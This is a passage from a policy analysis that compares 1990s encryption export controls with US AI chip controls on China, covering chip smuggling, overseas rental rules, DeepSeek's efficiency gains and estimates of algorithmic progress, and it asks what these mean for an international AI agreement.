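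A determined user needed only one good copy of encryption software, and could get it by downloading PGP, hiring programmers to implement a published algorithm, or copying a pirated disk. The National Research Council observed that major powers already used home-grown encryption that was unbreakable in practice, and that hostile states were the least likely to respect software copyright. Terrorist groups had even less reason than those states to apply for an export licence.

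The controls hurt the companies that obeyed them. Digital Data Security needed more than a year and three meetings in the United States to negotiate one sale to an American customer, partly because New Zealand officials kept changing what they would permit. Meanwhile, New Zealand's first public certification authority, a company that vouches for identities online, was using encryption technology from Ireland, Sweden and Britain. Digital Data Security was campaigning against the controls, so its account is partisan, but it was clearly at a disadvantage because it needed a permit for each customer, while its foreign competitors could hand out their programs at trade fairs.

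American companies could also get around the rules legally by selling a program without encryption to a foreign partner, which then added its own. Officials tried to prevent this by controlling programs with a "socket" into which users could plug encryption. That was harder with open-source software, because anyone abroad could rewrite the program to accept whatever encryption they liked.

### How the United States retreated

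The government first tried to trade stronger encryption for access to keys. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which used 80-bit keys and let federal agencies obtain them from official custodians. Nearly all the written comments opposed it, and few customers bought it. In 1996 the government moved most encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department, and offered companies two years of easier exports of 56-bit products if they promised to develop key recovery. In July 1998 a machine built by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a 56-bit DES key in under three days. That September the government eased the rules for 56-bit products without requiring companies to develop key recovery.

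Pressure for a larger change had several sources. Online commerce required encryption, and American computer companies made more than half their sales abroad. The armed forces wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, but companies had little reason to build strong security into products they could not export. A bill to loosen the controls passed five committees of the House of Representatives in 1999. That September Vice President Al Gore, who was running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support, announced new rules.

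In January 2000, the US government largely stopped using key length to decide which encryption products could be exported. Under the new rules, companies could export "retail" products of any strength after a single government review, and programmers could post open-source code online if they notified the government. The government kept some controls, particularly on sales to foreign governments and on products for protecting large communications networks, because those governments and networks were the main targets of American intelligence.

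The Wassenaar limits on mass-market software did not last either. After European governments learned of Echelon, an American-led interception network that many Europeans suspected of commercial spying, they became more eager to protect their own communications. In June 2000 the European Union announced that it would end controls on encryption exports between its members and to several close partners, and the United States followed with similar rules in July. Wassenaar later dropped the 64-bit limit for mass-market products, and the United States adopted this change in a rule in the Federal Register (2002).

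### What the controls achieved

The controls did have some effect. The National Research Council described their purpose as delay, and senior intelligence officials accepted that encryption would eventually spread. The Council concluded that the controls had slowed the use of encryption, because American products dominated the market and foreign companies had not filled the gap. Diffie and Landau, who opposed the policy, judge that it succeeded for forty of its fifty years.

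The export controls most clearly affected the default settings of common products. American law did not limit encryption at home, but companies disliked maintaining two versions. Netscape sold Americans a boxed browser with 128-bit encryption, but far more of them used the online version, which the company had limited to 40 bits so that it could be exported. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module, which American customers could replace but often did not. In 2015, after the policy had ended, researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and servers into using the old export-grade keys, which developers had never removed.

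It is unclear how much of the delay the controls caused. The National Research Council pointed out that few people used encryption even in the United States, where anyone could lawfully buy it, so lack of interest explains part of the slow uptake abroad. The controls worked best on people who used their software as it came. That was still valuable to an intelligence agency, because it could read every unencrypted message even if a few targets had obtained encryption.

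An agreement against catastrophic misuse of AI would gain much less from this kind of success. Keeping a dangerous capability from millions of indifferent users does little good if the few people determined to misuse it can still get it. An agreement meant to slow general adoption, or to give defenders time, could benefit more from controls that some people can evade.

### How far AI resembles encryption

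A published method for training AI models spreads the way RSA did, which fits the low excludability grade Sastry and colleagues gave algorithms. The encryption case is strong evidence against an agreement that relies on keeping published methods within its members' borders.

The encryption case is much weaker evidence about chips. PGP ran on an ordinary personal computer, so a buyer who had the program needed no special hardware to use it, whereas someone with a complete description of how to train a frontier model still needs many specialised chips. The National Research Council made a similar distinction in 1996, writing that governments could control encryption hardware in roughly the same way as traditional munitions, but not software that users could copy perfectly and send over a telephone line.

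Encryption also differs from AI in how much computing power greater strength requires. Moving from 40-bit to 128-bit keys took users almost no extra computing power, so no physical constraint helped enforce a limit on key length. A more capable AI model usually takes more computing power to train, which gives limits on chips some physical force, although better algorithms weaken it.

Released model weights are closer to PGP, although the largest models still need substantial hardware to run. If an AI agreement adopted Wassenaar's exemption for public-domain software, a developer could avoid the agreement's controls on a model by giving the weights away.

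## United States chip controls on China since 2022

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep the best AI chips from China. These controls are the main practical test of the claim that compute is excludable, and a demanding one, because China has money, skilled engineers and its own chip industry.

### Where the controls act

TSMC prints the circuits of Nvidia's chips with lithography machines, which project very fine patterns onto silicon wafers. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced of these machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. A packaging plant then joins each processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Nearly all of this memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

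The controls restrict China's access to finished chips and to the machines and memory it needs to make its own. The United States also claims authority over many foreign products that depend on American technology, so its rules can cover chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan. It still needs other governments to cooperate. According to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that publishes on AI risk, the American and Dutch governments have blocked sales of ASML's most advanced machines to China since 2019.

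### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. They applied to chips above certain performance levels, so Nvidia designed slower versions for China. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the limits a year later. In December 2024, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment. In January 2025, after researchers had found TSMC-made parts inside processors from the Chinese company Huawei, BIS required chip factories and packagers to check their customers more strictly.

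The United States then both tightened and loosened its controls in 2025. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, published in January, would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would scrap the rule and never enforced it. In April the government began requiring a licence to export the H20, one of the slower chips Nvidia made for China. It lifted that restriction in July, and China then restricted H20 imports.

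On 8 December 2025 the administration announced that it would allow sales of the H200 to China. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, calls it the most powerful AI chip the United States had ever approved for China. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption that officials would refuse such licences with case-by-case review. Among other conditions, the rule caps shipments of each product to China at half the volume that goes to American customers (Federal Register, 2026). 80,000 Hours reports that Beijing told its AI companies to hold off buying to protect China's own chip industry.

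In November 2026 the bureau used *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) to close much of the largest remaining gap in the controls, the rental of chips abroad.

### Smuggling

Smuggling was probably small in scale at first. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, guessed that hundreds of controlled chips, or possibly a few thousand, would reach China in 2023. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a congressional committee cites industry sources who said that large operations were under way by early 2024. It also describes how smugglers prepared for inspections by copying the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines. Any international chip registry would have to guard against this.

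Researchers measure the chip trade in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that a chip's value in H100-equivalents is its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic divided by the H100's. A newer chip may count as two or more.

The largest criminal case concerns servers made by the American company Supermicro. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert servers to China, as the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that the case involves about 141,000 H100-equivalents, worth $2.5 billion, counting everything sold to an alleged front company. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth of servers to China, but it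 also alleges that most of the front company's orders went there.

Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out computing power, is the best-known company suspected of diverting chips to China. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, according to reporting cited by Epoch AI, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The roughly 50,000 missing chips would amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents. The gap does not prove that the chips reached China, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

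The official account comes from a joint statement by the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The following month Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company in person. The Department of Justice then took over the criminal investigation but did not announce any charges in the statement.

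The case became a scandal in November 2026, after press reports of a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Alice Huang, the founder of Megaspeed. Jensen Huang resigned, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. Raj reports in *Explained* that the government put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist the same day. The listing came 17 months after the inspection, a delay Senator Maria Cantwell had complained about in a letter described in MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

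Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is roughly a third of all the compute in China and 3% of the world's. Epoch used two methods. The first adds up the chips in indictments and press investigations, adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases, and gives a median of about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the volume each might handle, and gives a median of about 700,000.

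Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI assumes a range of about 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its two methods agree, but this supports the estimate only moderately because some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence. If the methods share an error, averaging them also makes the interval too narrow. An earlier estimate by a ChinaTalk analyst, 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, falls well within Epoch AI's interval, but it built on the same CNAS work that Epoch AI used for its second method.

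Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Enforcement can reduce this trade. According to 80,000 Hours, Malaysia began to require export permits after the United States threatened to restrict its chip supply, and Chinese server imports from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%. Some of that trade may have moved to other routes.

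### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can use American chips without importing them by renting servers in other countries. 80,000 Hours reports that in 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with training data on hard drives, 15 in each suitcase, because sending it over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers full of Nvidia chips and planned to fly home with the finished model. 80,000 Hours considers rental the largest channel through which China gets American compute.

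For years, companies headquartered in China could apparently rent computing time on AI chips in third countries legally. The 2023 rule covered chips exported to those countries "for an entity" headquartered in China but did not expressly mention selling computing time to one, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. Under earlier official advice, quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), export rules did not apply to the service of providing computing capacity. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips. BIS now maintains that the 2023 rule always covered rental.

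Nobody has published a good estimate of how much compute Chinese companies rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* calculates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 through 2025 were available to rent. This is an upper limit on how much Chinese companies could be renting, since customers everywhere compete for those chips.

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence when a data centre anywhere gives a company headquartered in China, or in another country under an American arms embargo, access to more than a set amount of advanced computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100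 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800, and about 760 H100s reach the threshold. Linked data centres count together, and the rule also covers access through intermediaries. Data centres that run only commercial recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops, are exempt.

The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers must obtain permission by 17 February 2027 to continue doing so.

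Reuters reported in late November that Zhipu, a Beijing developer also known as Z.ai, had planned to release its flagship model GLM-5.5 that month but had not done so (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, carried by The Business Times). An unnamed source said the new restrictions could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot, which rents its computing power and prefers overseas providers, expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all overseas access. It was already looking for capacity in Europe.

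These reports are early and anonymous, and the rule cannot explain why GLM-5.5 was late in November, because the rule had been in force for only days. The same source blamed that delay partly on American companies' defences against distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. The forecasts are still evidence about the earlier controls, because losing overseas chips would not double Moonshot's release interval if it could replace them with smuggled or Chinese ones.

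*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from Tom's Hardware, cites a Bloomberg report that the crackdown had left data centres in the region with spare capacity. This suggests that Chinese customers had been a large part of their business.

### Huawei and domestic production

Huawei's Ascend processors are China's leading substitute for Nvidia's. Without ASML's best machines, Chinese factories must print fine circuits with older equipment in repeated steps, which costs more and produces more defective chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei plans large improvements, but Epoch AI thinks that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory.

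The memory shortage is already severe. 80,000 Hours reports that only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips in 2026 used Chinese-made memory, and that the rest relied on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes. Stockpiles can delay the effect of a control for a year or two, so Huawei may not be able to sustain its current output.

Each chip is also much slower than its American rivals. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT will perform one quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, about half the speed of Nvidia's H100 from 2022. In 4-bit arithmetic it will reach two quadrillion, while Nvidia's new Rubin chip reaches 35 to 50 quadrillion depending on the workload. Huawei can partly compensate by linking more chips and using more electricity, but Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's largest known data centre, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the capacity of Colossus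 2, the world's largest AI data centre.

Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that the programming tools for Chinese chips are also unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for several more years whenever they can get them. Some have bought Nvidia gaming and design graphics cards that fall just under the export limits. According to 80,000 Hours, Chinese firms bought more than a million of these cards for AI work in 2026.

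### The claim that America has 16 times China's compute

80,000 Hours writes that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, but gives no source. Epoch AI's import data indicate a smaller gap of about seven to one, with 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ending up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China.

Differences in what is counted may explain part of the gap. Epoch AI's smuggling study implies that China had legally imported or made about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, out of some 22 million worldwide. Excluding smuggled chips, China's share is about 5.5% and the American lead is about 13 to one. Counting chips that American companies own in other countries would increase the lead further, while counting the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad would reduce it. Neither published ratio appears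 to include this rented compute. Seven to one is the better-supported figure for chips physically in each country.

The United States has a larger lead over China in producing AI compute than in possessing it. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States produces about 50 times as much as China, counting chips that American companies design. China has much more compute than it makes because most of it comes from American chips, which 80,000 Hours expects to provide about two thirds of Chinese AI compute at the end of 2027.

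### How many chips a training run needs

Whether the leaks matter depends on how many chips it takes to train a dangerous model. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Suppose that 40% of this is useful, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, and that the run lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip then contributes

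4 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 7.8 × 10<sup>6</sup> ≈ 3.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP.

A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take about 32,000 chips, and a run of 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, about the size of DeepSeek's best-known 2024 run, would take about 1,000. The table shows how many such runs the estimated smuggled stock could support at once if buyers pooled all of it.

| Size of run (FLOP) | H100s for 90 days | Runs from 290,000 | Runs from 660,000 | Runs from 1.6 million |
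|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | about 1,000 | 300 | 680 | 1,700 |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | about 32,000 | 9 | 21 | 50 |
| 10<sup>27</sup> | about 320,000 | fewer than 1 | 2 | 5 |

Buyers have not pooled the chips. Smugglers sold many of them in lots of dozens or hundreds, but a large training run needs thousands of working chips on one fast network. The largest order by a single broker in Epoch AI's table was for 4,800 chips, enough for about 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 90 days. However, the Supermicro case alone involved enough compute for four training runs of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP each, if most of it arrived and a few large companies bought it.

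A developer can also use fewer chips by training for longer. A year-long run would need only about 8,000 chips to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, although in a commercial race the model would be out of date by the time it was finished.

By the same arithmetic, a Chinese company could rent 750 H100s, just below the new rental rule's threshold, and complete a run of 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in under four months without anyone needing a licence. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take more than ten years on 750 chips, so the threshold makes it impractical. If a dangerous capability needed only the smaller run, regulators would have to lower the threshold to a few dozen chips to prevent it, and then check many ordinary businesses.

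### Failure or delay

Jensen Huang and others have called the controls a failure, and there is some evidence for this view. To prevent even one run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 90 days, enforcement would have had to stop about 95% of the chips that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled. Chinese companies also rented the same kinds of chips, which required no smuggling. An agreement that depended on keeping every outsider below 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would almost certainly fail against a country like China.

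There is better evidence that the controls delay China. Chinese buyers have paid a premium for smuggled chips, which they would not do if they could easily get enough elsewhere. In two cases where Epoch AI lists both prices, the black-market price was about 1.3 and 2 times the manufacturer's. At double the price, a developer gets half as much compute for the same money. Smuggled chips also matter less as the industry grows. Epoch AI reports that the American chip company Broadcom shipped AI chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, about three times the central estimate for all chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

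80,000 Hours cites an estimate that China's shortage of compute should put its models about 13 months behind America's, but tests show a gap of about half that. It says Chinese developers made up the difference through distillation. If so, the chip controls worked better than the measured gap suggests. An agreement meant to keep a capability from outsiders would still gain only the shorter delay, because the capability is harmful however they obtain it.

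No one can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls. Beijing's restrictions on H20 and H200 imports also reduced China's chip supply, so the U.S. controls did not cause the entire shortage.

Like other embargoes, the controls may also speed up the development of domestic substitutes, because they give Chinese chipmakers customers who have to help fix their software. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems for its processors. Huang argues that selling more Nvidia chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. He has a financial interest in this conclusion, but the mechanism is plausible.

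China's response to the H200 counts against Huang's remedy of loosening the controls. When the United States offered the chips, Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying them, so the offer did not end its determination to build an independent industry. Selling the chips would have given China more compute immediately in exchange for slowing its switch to domestic chips, a delay Beijing was already trying to prevent.

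Controls on chipmaking equipment and memory are more important in the long run than controls on chips. The chip ban creates demand for Huawei's processors, but the shortage of equipment and memory limits how many Huawei can supply. If China learns to make both, the chip ban will protect Chinese chipmakers from competition with Nvidia without denying China much compute.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), expects the new rental rule to widen the performance gap in the near term but make China less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. He considers the real benchmark to be how well Chinese models perform when trained entirely on domestic chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be critical for learning whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close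 to Western performance.

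## DeepSeek and the falling cost of reaching a given capability

Chip controls limit how much computing power outsiders have, but better methods let them do more with it. The Chinese start-up DeepSeek drew worldwide attention to this in January 2025, when it released R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers and that rivalled the best American models. DeepSeek had built it on V3, a general model released a month earlier, for a reported training cost of about $6 million, while American companies were spending tens of millions. As 80,000 Hours recounts, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, and many commentators concluded that China had caught up.

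### What the $6 million paid for

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) estimates the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour. The estimate covers only V3. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had modified to comply with the American export rules of 2022. Nearly all of this time went into pre-training, in which the model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in less than two months.

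The sum leaves out earlier research and the trial runs DeepSeek used to choose its methods and data. It also leaves out the training of R1, although DeepSeek used a model from the R1 series to improve V3's reasoning. A company that wants its own cluster must also buy the chips first. The $6 million is therefore roughly the price of repeating the final run for someone who already knows what to do. It is a poor measure of what DeepSeek spent but a better guide to what an imitator would need, because the report describes the methods in detail.

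### How V3 saved compute

An ordinary language model uses all its weights to process each token. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them at a time. Most of its layers contain 256 small sub-networks, called experts, and a routing step picks the eight that best suit the token. Researchers estimate training compute as six operations per active weight per token, which gives

6 × 37 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 14.8 × 10<sup>12</sup> ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

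Using every weight for every token would have taken 18 times as much, although such a model would probably also have performed better.

DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, where most developers used 16 bits. Shorter numbers take less memory, and chips process them faster, but their rounding errors can build up and spoil the training. DeepSeek kept the most sensitive steps at higher precision and says it was the first to show that the method works for a very large model.

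A third method mainly saves memory when people use the model. To produce each new token, a language model uses stored data about all the earlier ones. V3 compresses these data into a much shorter list of numbers with a technique called latent attention. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), this technique shrinks the stored data by up to 93.3%, so each chip can handle more users or longer texts.

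Other developers adopted these methods quickly. *Hardware-Centric Analysis of DeepSeek's Multi-Head Latent Attention* (2025) cites two papers from February 2025 on adapting latent attention to models designed without it. The Huawei paper describes how to run V3 and R1 on Huawei's processors. Lambert writes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026) that many Chinese laboratories build on their peers' innovations in this way.

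DeepSeek is no longer the obvious leader among them. In February 2026, Lambert named Zhipu's GLM-5 the leading open-weight model. 80,000 Hours estimated in late 2026 that China's best models were about six and a half months behind America's.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Algorithmic efficiency is a measure of how little compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of capability. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, combine it with the price of hardware. If a developer spends i dollars on training compute, a hardware function f<sub>h</sub> converts the money into operations, and an algorithmic function f<sub>a</sub> converts the operations into performance p:

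p = f<sub>a</sub>(f<sub>h</sub>(i)).

Both functions improve over time, which has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more people can afford it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, so the richest developers can reach capabilities that nobody had before. In the paper's example, a large investor reaches a new capability first, followed by a company with a moderate budget and then an individual, by which time the large investor has moved well ahead.

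The performance effect matters most when the members of an agreement want to stay ahead of their rivals, but the access effect matters more when a capability is dangerous in anyone's hands. A group that can design a pathogen with its model is just as dangerous even if a company elsewhere has a better model.

A lead helps against such a group only if the leaders can use it for defence. Pilz and colleagues think this may work in computer security, where defenders could use a stronger model to find flaws before attackers with weaker models exploit them. They are less hopeful about biology, because even a very capable protein model may not yield a cure for a toxic agent designed with a slightly weaker one.

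If the members also limit their own training, they give up some of the performance effect while the access effect continues for everyone else. Pilz and colleagues expect that during a long pause, more and more developers would become able to build the models the pause was meant to prevent. They doubt that even strict international oversight of compute could fully control this.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

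Estimates of how much the compute needed to reach a fixed capability falls each year range from a factor of about 3 to a factor of about 60. They differ partly because they measure different things.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared how well 231 models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English. It started with a scaling law, an equation that relates a model's prediction error to its number of weights and the amount of training data. It added terms that let each weight and each piece of data become more effective every year, then fitted the equation to the results. The compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months, so it fell by a factor of nearly 3 each year. The study covers only pre-training,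 so it misses later techniques such as the training that taught R1 to reason.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single capability scale using their scores on 38 tests. They then assumed that

C = k log F + b,

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is the benefit of extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way. They attributed the remaining improvement over time to b, which rose by 0.297 a year. With an average k of 0.168, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

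The result depends heavily on k, and the estimate of k comes from only 12 models in three families. One family implies a yearly fall by a factor of 4 and another by a factor of 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50.

The highest estimate comes from Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (Scher, 2025) measures how quickly the training compute that later developers need to reach an existing capability falls. For each of several scores on an index combining 10 tests, Scher listed the models from 2023 to 2025 that set a new low for the compute used to reach that score, then fitted a line through them. The median line implied that the compute needed fell 16-fold a year. An average weighted by how much he trusted each line implied about 60-fold. After considering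 other research, he settled on 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues, objected that Scher's method was unreliable because its estimates of the yearly fall ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, depending on the score. Newer models may also score well because their developers trained them for the tests, or because they use more compute while answering. But Shah agreed that 3-fold a year was too low for catch-up progress. For one score, Scher forecast a 20-fold fall over the following year, and Shah forecast a fall of about 13-fold.

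Catch-up progress is the better measure for a control agreement because it describes how soon outsiders can match what the leaders have already done. It includes gains from distillation, which the main calculation by Ho and colleagues in 2025 tried to exclude. Outsiders will benefit from distillation unless the agreement also limits their use of the leaders' models. If much of the catch-up depends on distillation, Scher's figures would overstate how fast an outsider could advance without it.

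Anson Ho, first author on the 2024 and 2025 papers, now guesses that the fall is about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he notes that this would make V3 a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which OpenAI released almost six years earlier, although their designs are fairly similar. He suspects that much of the gain came from better training data, including data generated by other models. Some may also come from methods that save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones.

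### How long a fixed threshold lasts

The wait until a smaller training run can reach a dangerous capability equals the logarithm of the factor by which the required compute must fall, divided by the logarithm of the factor by which it falls each year. The delay from a limit on chips follows the same formula. The table applies it to the competing estimates, assuming the capability takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to reach today.

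| Yearly fall | Source of the estimate | Years to 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Years to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Years to 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 9.5 |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 5.8 |
| 16 times | Scher, median | 1.3 | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| 60 times | Scher, weighted average | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.5 |

The first level is about the size of V3's training run, which a Chinese company could complete on rented chips without an American licence. At V3's cost per operation, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would cost about $160 million and one of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP about $1.6 million. A single H100 can reach the last level in about three months.

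Lowering a regulatory threshold to keep pace helps only in data centres that inspectors already monitor. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that developers will also be able to train dangerous models on small, unmonitored clusters. The paper suggests that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train such a model.

The last column of the table is the least reliable, because it assumes that efficiency gains are equally large at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments suggesting that they are not. In very small training runs of about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP, all the innovations tested together reduced the compute needed by a factor of only about 8 compared with an older kind of model. The researchers estimated a factor of more than 20,000 at 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, but their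 experiments stopped at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, so that estimate is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude.

Evidence from finished models suggests that large efficiency gains do extend to models trained with less compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the compute needed for some modest capabilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000 over the period it studied. This makes a slow first 100-fold reduction less likely for a capability that now needs 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, but it does not show whether that capability could ever be trained on one chip.

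### Cheaper chips and cheaper use

Cheaper hardware lets more developers pay for a training run, though the run still takes the same number of operations. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys in machine-learning chips doubled about every two years. If efficiency also triples each year, this hardware trend shortens the time it takes for costs to fall a hundredfold from 4.2 years to 3.2. If efficiency improves 60-fold each year, the trend makes almost no difference.

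On these figures, DeepSeek's low cost was not a sharp break from the trend. Pilz and colleagues cite a report that GPT-4, which OpenAI released 21 months before V3, cost up to $100 million to train. If training efficiency tripled each year and chip prices fell at their usual rate, that cost would have fallen to about $8 million by V3's release. The comparison is rough because the two figures may not cover the same expenses and V3 performs better than the original GPT-4.

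The price of using models has fallen even faster. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites estimates that the price of a fixed capability falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score. These figures partly reflect cheaper chips, changes in pricing, and developers' choice to spend more on training so that a small model can match a large one. They usually measure the price per token, and newer models may use many more tokens to answer the same question. Scher cites a study that corrected for token use and found that prices fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, or about 3 after excluding the effects of competition and cheaper hardware.

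Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best models that could run on a single high-end gaming graphics card matched the performance that frontier models had reached a year or less earlier. This lag applies to running models that a large developer has already trained and released, not to building them.

Outsiders who lack a large data centre might instead spread training over many small ones. The chips in a training run must repeatedly exchange updates to the model, and connections between distant sites are much slower than cables inside a building. Developers can let each site work longer between exchanges, but this usually makes training less efficient. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, published by MIRI in April 2026, considers whether covert distributed training could undermine international restrictions. Better algorithms make such training easier because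 they reduce the computation needed to reach a given capability, and a smaller run needs fewer sites and less communication between them.

### Why the leaders can stay ahead

While old capabilities become cheaper, leading developers are spending more. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the training compute of frontier language models grows fivefold each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the largest runs have probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

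The formula for the threshold can be extended to show what this growth does to the lag. Suppose that everyone's efficiency improves by a factor of r each year and the leaders also use 5 times as much compute each year, while an outsider's compute stays fixed. The outsider still reaches every capability the leaders have today, but its lag behind the frontier grows each year by

log 5 / log 5r years.

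This is about seven months a year if r is 3 and about three and a half months if r is 60. Chip controls could therefore preserve a growing lead even while failing to keep any particular capability from spreading.

The leaders cannot keep expanding their training runs at this rate indefinitely. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year, so frontier training runs are taking a growing share of the supply. When the growth of these runs slows, the outsider's lag will also grow more slowly.

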